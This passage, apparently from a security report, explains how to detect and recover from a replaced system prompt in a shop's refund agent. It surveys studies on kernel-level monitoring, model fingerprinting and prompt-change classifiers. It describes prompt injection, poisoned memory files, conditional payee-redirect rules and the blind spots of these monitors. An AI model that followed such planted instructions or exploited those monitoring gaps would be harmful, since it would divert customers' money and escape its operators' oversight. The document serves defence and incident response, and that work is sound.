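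*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for agent logs, states that once an attacker has taken over the host, such a system can only preserve the earlier history and can't guarantee that new entries are true. Copying the log off the machine every minute instead of every day therefore shortens the period of the log that an intruder can rewrite, but doesn't make later entries reliable.

### What operating-system records can detect

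A program must send a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file, start another program or connect to another computer. These requests are called system calls, and a record of them does not depend on how the agent describes its work.

King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, tested how well such records reveal attacks. They captured 4,047 sessions of Claude Code running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, with each session in its own container (an isolated environment). For each session they kept the system calls (about 3,500 recorded events on average), the list of available tools and the agent's transcript. They then used ten detectors to classify sessions as malicious or harmless from the kernel evidence (the system calls), the application evidence (the tool list and transcript), or both.

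The study covers three kinds of attacker, none of whom replaces the system prompt. The first controls a tool package that the user installs, the second plants instructions in content the agent reads, and the third is a user who asks for something harmful under a benign pretext.

The study gives detection and false-alarm rates for its test of the tampered packages. The attack took effect in 731 of that test's 1,871 sessions.

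| Detector | Evidence | Attacks detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco's mcp-scanner, a rule-based scanner | Tool list only | 15.9% | 16.3% |
| Qwen3-80B, given examples | Both | 73.2% | 7.3% |
| TabPFN, a model for tabular data | Both | 91.7% | 4.0% |
| XGBoost, a standard statistical classifier | Both | 92.2% | 3.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained for the task | Kernel only | 98.1% | 2.6% |

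Falco, a widely used tool that applies fixed rules to system calls, flagged every session in the collection, including the harmless ones. Its default rules treat starting a command shell as suspicious, but coding agents do this constantly.

The best rates in the table are optimistic, because the detectors were trained on the same types of attack. For unfamiliar types, the study reports AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random malicious session above a random harmless one (0.5 is no better than guessing). XGBoost scored 0.70 with application evidence, 0.75 with kernel evidence and 0.85 with both. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.92 with kernel evidence alone, but only 0.76 when the researchers hid most network addresses and temporary file names and retrained it, so part of its success depended on details that may differ in a real attack.

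Even a 2.6% false-alarm rate creates work. At 400 harmless sessions a day, it would mean about ten false alarms.

The nearest case to prompt replacement is a poisoned memory file, such as CLAUDE.md, which the agent reads in a later session. If a replaced prompt told the shop's coding agent to collect and upload passwords, the agent would have to open the same files and make the same kinds of connection as it would after reading a poisoned document. It is therefore reasonable to infer from the study that kernel records could reveal the theft, but the study's detection rates do not carry over to prompt replacement.

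The records would probably not reveal a redirected refund. Under either prompt, the harness connects to the same payment service and sends one short encrypted message, and only the account number inside it differs. King and colleagues found that typical malicious and harmless sessions looked nearly alike on the counts they compared, but the top 1% of malicious sessions started at least 23,453 programs each, compared with at least 63 for the top 1% of harmless sessions. A redirected refund would not produce such an extreme count.

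Two further limits would apply to either agent. The detectors checked each session after it had ended, too late to stop a payment. King and colleagues also assumed that the recording software was intact, although it ran in the same container as the agent. *Agent-Sentry* (2026), which limits agents by tracking how their actions arise, excludes prompt replacement by assuming that the system prompt is trustworthy.

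### Why identifying the model is not enough

A deployer might try to detect a replaced prompt by observing the agent's behaviour. Researchers have had considerable success with a related problem, checking whether a service runs the model it advertises.

*Who Is Behind the Harness?* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents LIDAR, a method that identifies the model behind a coding agent. LIDAR gives the agent three small programming tasks, each in two versions. The tasks show whether the agent checks its own work, how it reacts when a test run fails for a temporary reason, and what it does when a test contradicts the user's instructions. LIDAR converts the six runs into 272 measurements, such as whether the agent ran a test after its last edit, and compares them with measurements from earlier runs of known models.

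LIDAR identified the right model out of 24 in 91.4% to 98.9% of cases, depending on which of three harnesses the agent used. When the service might be running a model outside LIDAR's reference set, it correctly identified only 71% to 76% of the known models and mistook 12% to 15% of the samples from unknown models for known ones.

In the earlier formula T = A(S, U, H, C), LIDAR tests whether the model behind A has changed, whereas prompt replacement changes S. Even if LIDAR worked perfectly, it would correctly report that the refund agent still ran on the expected model, and the shop would not learn that the prompt had been replaced.

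Changes to the instructions should also affect a model identification method as little as possible. Wang and colleagues tested LIDAR on six models by adding a hidden system instruction to conceal each model's identity. Its accuracy stayed at 100% with one harness and fell from 97.2% to 91.7% with another. A prompt that changed how the agent tests its code might disturb the measurements more. LIDAR would then report a different or unknown model, and the deployer would investigate a change of model instead of a change of prompt.

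*Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents* (White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) addresses the more relevant problem with a classifier that reads two conversations and judges whether the same model and system prompt produced both. In the main test, only the system prompt could differ. The classifier scored 0.77, on the same scale as AUROC, with one conversation from each agent and 0.94 with 50 from each.

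At one setting with 50 conversations, it recognised 76% of the matching pairs of agents and wrongly matched 7% of the different ones. A shop that used it as an alarm at that setting would miss about 7% of replacements and get a false alarm in 24% of checks when nothing had changed.

The prompts in that test differed in role, length and style of reasoning. A changed payee rule is much harder to detect. In a separate experiment, classifiers trained on labelled conversations could tell a prompt from a short summary of it with nearly 99% accuracy, but from a paraphrase with less than 80%. A new account number in an otherwise identical prompt may not affect the conversation, and the classifier is given only the conversation, not the tool calls.

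### Routine test requests

The shop can test the tool calls directly. Each night, it could send the live agent 20 refund requests for orders that the shop placed and paid for with its own cards. The shop knows the correct call for each request, including the payee, and can compare it with the payment service's log. The requests must go through the same plugin, prompt and network route as a customer's. A test on the staging copy would miss the replacement, because that copy would still have the approved prompt.

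This would quickly catch a rule that redirects every refund, but it is much more likely to miss a conditional instruction. If the instruction fires in 1 of 200 requests and the test requests resemble those of real customers, the formula for clean runs on the staging copy gives a chance of 0.995²⁰, or about 90%, that 20 test requests all fail to trigger it.

| Test requests | Chance that none triggers the instruction |
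|---|---|
| 20 | 90% |
| 100 | 61% |
| 200 | 37% |
| 600 | 5% |

At 20 new requests a night, the shop would need 30 nights to reach 600. In that time the instruction would take effect about twice a day among 400 customers, so the attacker would collect around 60 refunds, or $2,400.

As on the staging copy, the formula holds only if the requests vary. Fixed requests let the shop compare one night with the next, but it should add new ones that cover different products, amounts and reasons. It should also change the customer names, because an attacker who learns them can write an exception for them into the prompt.

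A more sensitive test may be possible. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) looks for inputs that leave a model almost evenly divided between two first tokens. A slight change to the model can make one token clearly more likely, so sending these inputs again can reveal the change. This costs about a thirtieth as much as the cheapest comparable method.

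The study includes system prompt changes among those a provider might make, though its mathematical analysis concerns changes to the model's weights. In principle, the method can detect conditional instructions, because the added sentence is in the model's input on every request, even when its condition is not met. But a new date in the prompt or a harmless update by the provider could cause a false alarm. The shop would also need to control the model's randomness setting, which a commercial plugin may not allow.

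### Comparing real actions with a baseline

Test requests check only a sample of the agent's behaviour, but the payment log records every refund. Each night, software can compare the day's refunds with the original payment methods, which would flag both of the redirected ones.

If the refund tool still accepts any payee, the list would also contain honest refunds to customers with expired cards, about eight a day at the earlier rate of 2%. Two redirected refunds a day would raise the average to ten, but over a quarter of ordinary days would have ten or more by chance. An alarm based on the count would therefore miss an attacker who diverts two refunds a day, though it would catch one who diverts 20.

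The details of the refunds are more informative than their number. If one account receives refunds for two unrelated customers, the shop should call both, although an attacker with enough accounts can avoid reusing one. The shop could also have the payment service, not the agent, send each customer a message with the amount and the last digits of the receiving account. The customer is the person most likely to recognise a wrong account, and would get the message long before giving up on the money.

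The baseline has to come from a period when the shop had verified the prompt. Otherwise, it may already include the attacker's refunds.

### Recovery, step by step

Suppose an attacker uses the shop's shared password to add a rule that sends refunds for coffee machines to another account. These make up 1 of every 200 requests. On the tenth day, a customer complains about a missing refund, and the payment log shows an account nobody recognises. The shop should then work in this order:

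1. **Suspend the agent's credentials.** The shop does this at the payment service and the order database, so that it takes effect whatever the prompt contains. It should also close the chat, because an agent without credentials can still ask customers for their card numbers. Staff handle refunds in the meantime.
2. **Preserve the running prompt and the logs.** Someone copies the complete system-role text, including tool descriptions and supplier instructions, to storage that neither the agent nor the shared login can reach. If the prompt may exist only in the harness's memory, they must copy it before restarting anything. The shop also asks the plugin supplier, the model provider and the payment company to keep their records, which they might otherwise delete on schedule.
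3. **Find the first and last request that used the altered prompt.** A log of prompt hashes answers this directly. The shop should look for every unapproved hash, since the attacker may have tried several versions. The time of the edit is only a rough guide, because some harnesses keep using an old prompt until a conversation ends. Without reliable records, the period has to start at the last time someone verified the prompt.
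4. **Review every action in that period.** Ten days contain about 4,000 requests. Software can compare the payees, but staff should also look for customer records the agent had no reason to open, refunds it wrongly refused and cases it failed to pass on. For the coding agent, the review would include every file it changed.
5. **Restore the approved prompt.** The text should come from the signed release, because a recent backup may contain the attacker's rule. The agent stays out of service, and the shop ends all old conversations and clears any notes the agent saved under the altered prompt.
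6. **Close the foothold.** Here, that means replacing the shared login with the separate accounts and second approver from the shop's review. If the shop can't determine how the attacker got in, it should keep the agent offline.
7. **Change exposed credentials.** These include the agent's keys and any passwords the attacker could have read or used. The shop changes them after closing the foothold, so that the attacker can't simply read the new ones. It then checks the prompt's hash once more and puts the agent back into service.
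8. **Inform those affected.** The shop pays the 20 customers who lost refunds and tells anyone whose data the agent exposed. Legal deadlines may require some notices before the earlier steps are finished. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, generally allows 72 hours to report a breach of personal data to the authorities.

### What goes wrong if the prompt comes first

Pasting the good prompt over the bad one in the shop's admin panel would destroy the best evidence. The panel keeps no earlier versions, so this would erase the coffee-machine rule, the attacker's account number and the time of the change.

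Staff would then not know which refunds to look for or how far back to search. If someone last verified the prompt 90 days ago, they would have to review 36,000 requests instead of 4,000.

The attack might not stop. Conversations already under way could continue on the old text with working credentials. The attacker would still have the password, would see that the rule was gone, and could add a less noticeable one. If the shop then sent its 20 test requests, a clean result would be weak evidence that the attack was over, because the same test would probably have missed the attacker's first rule.
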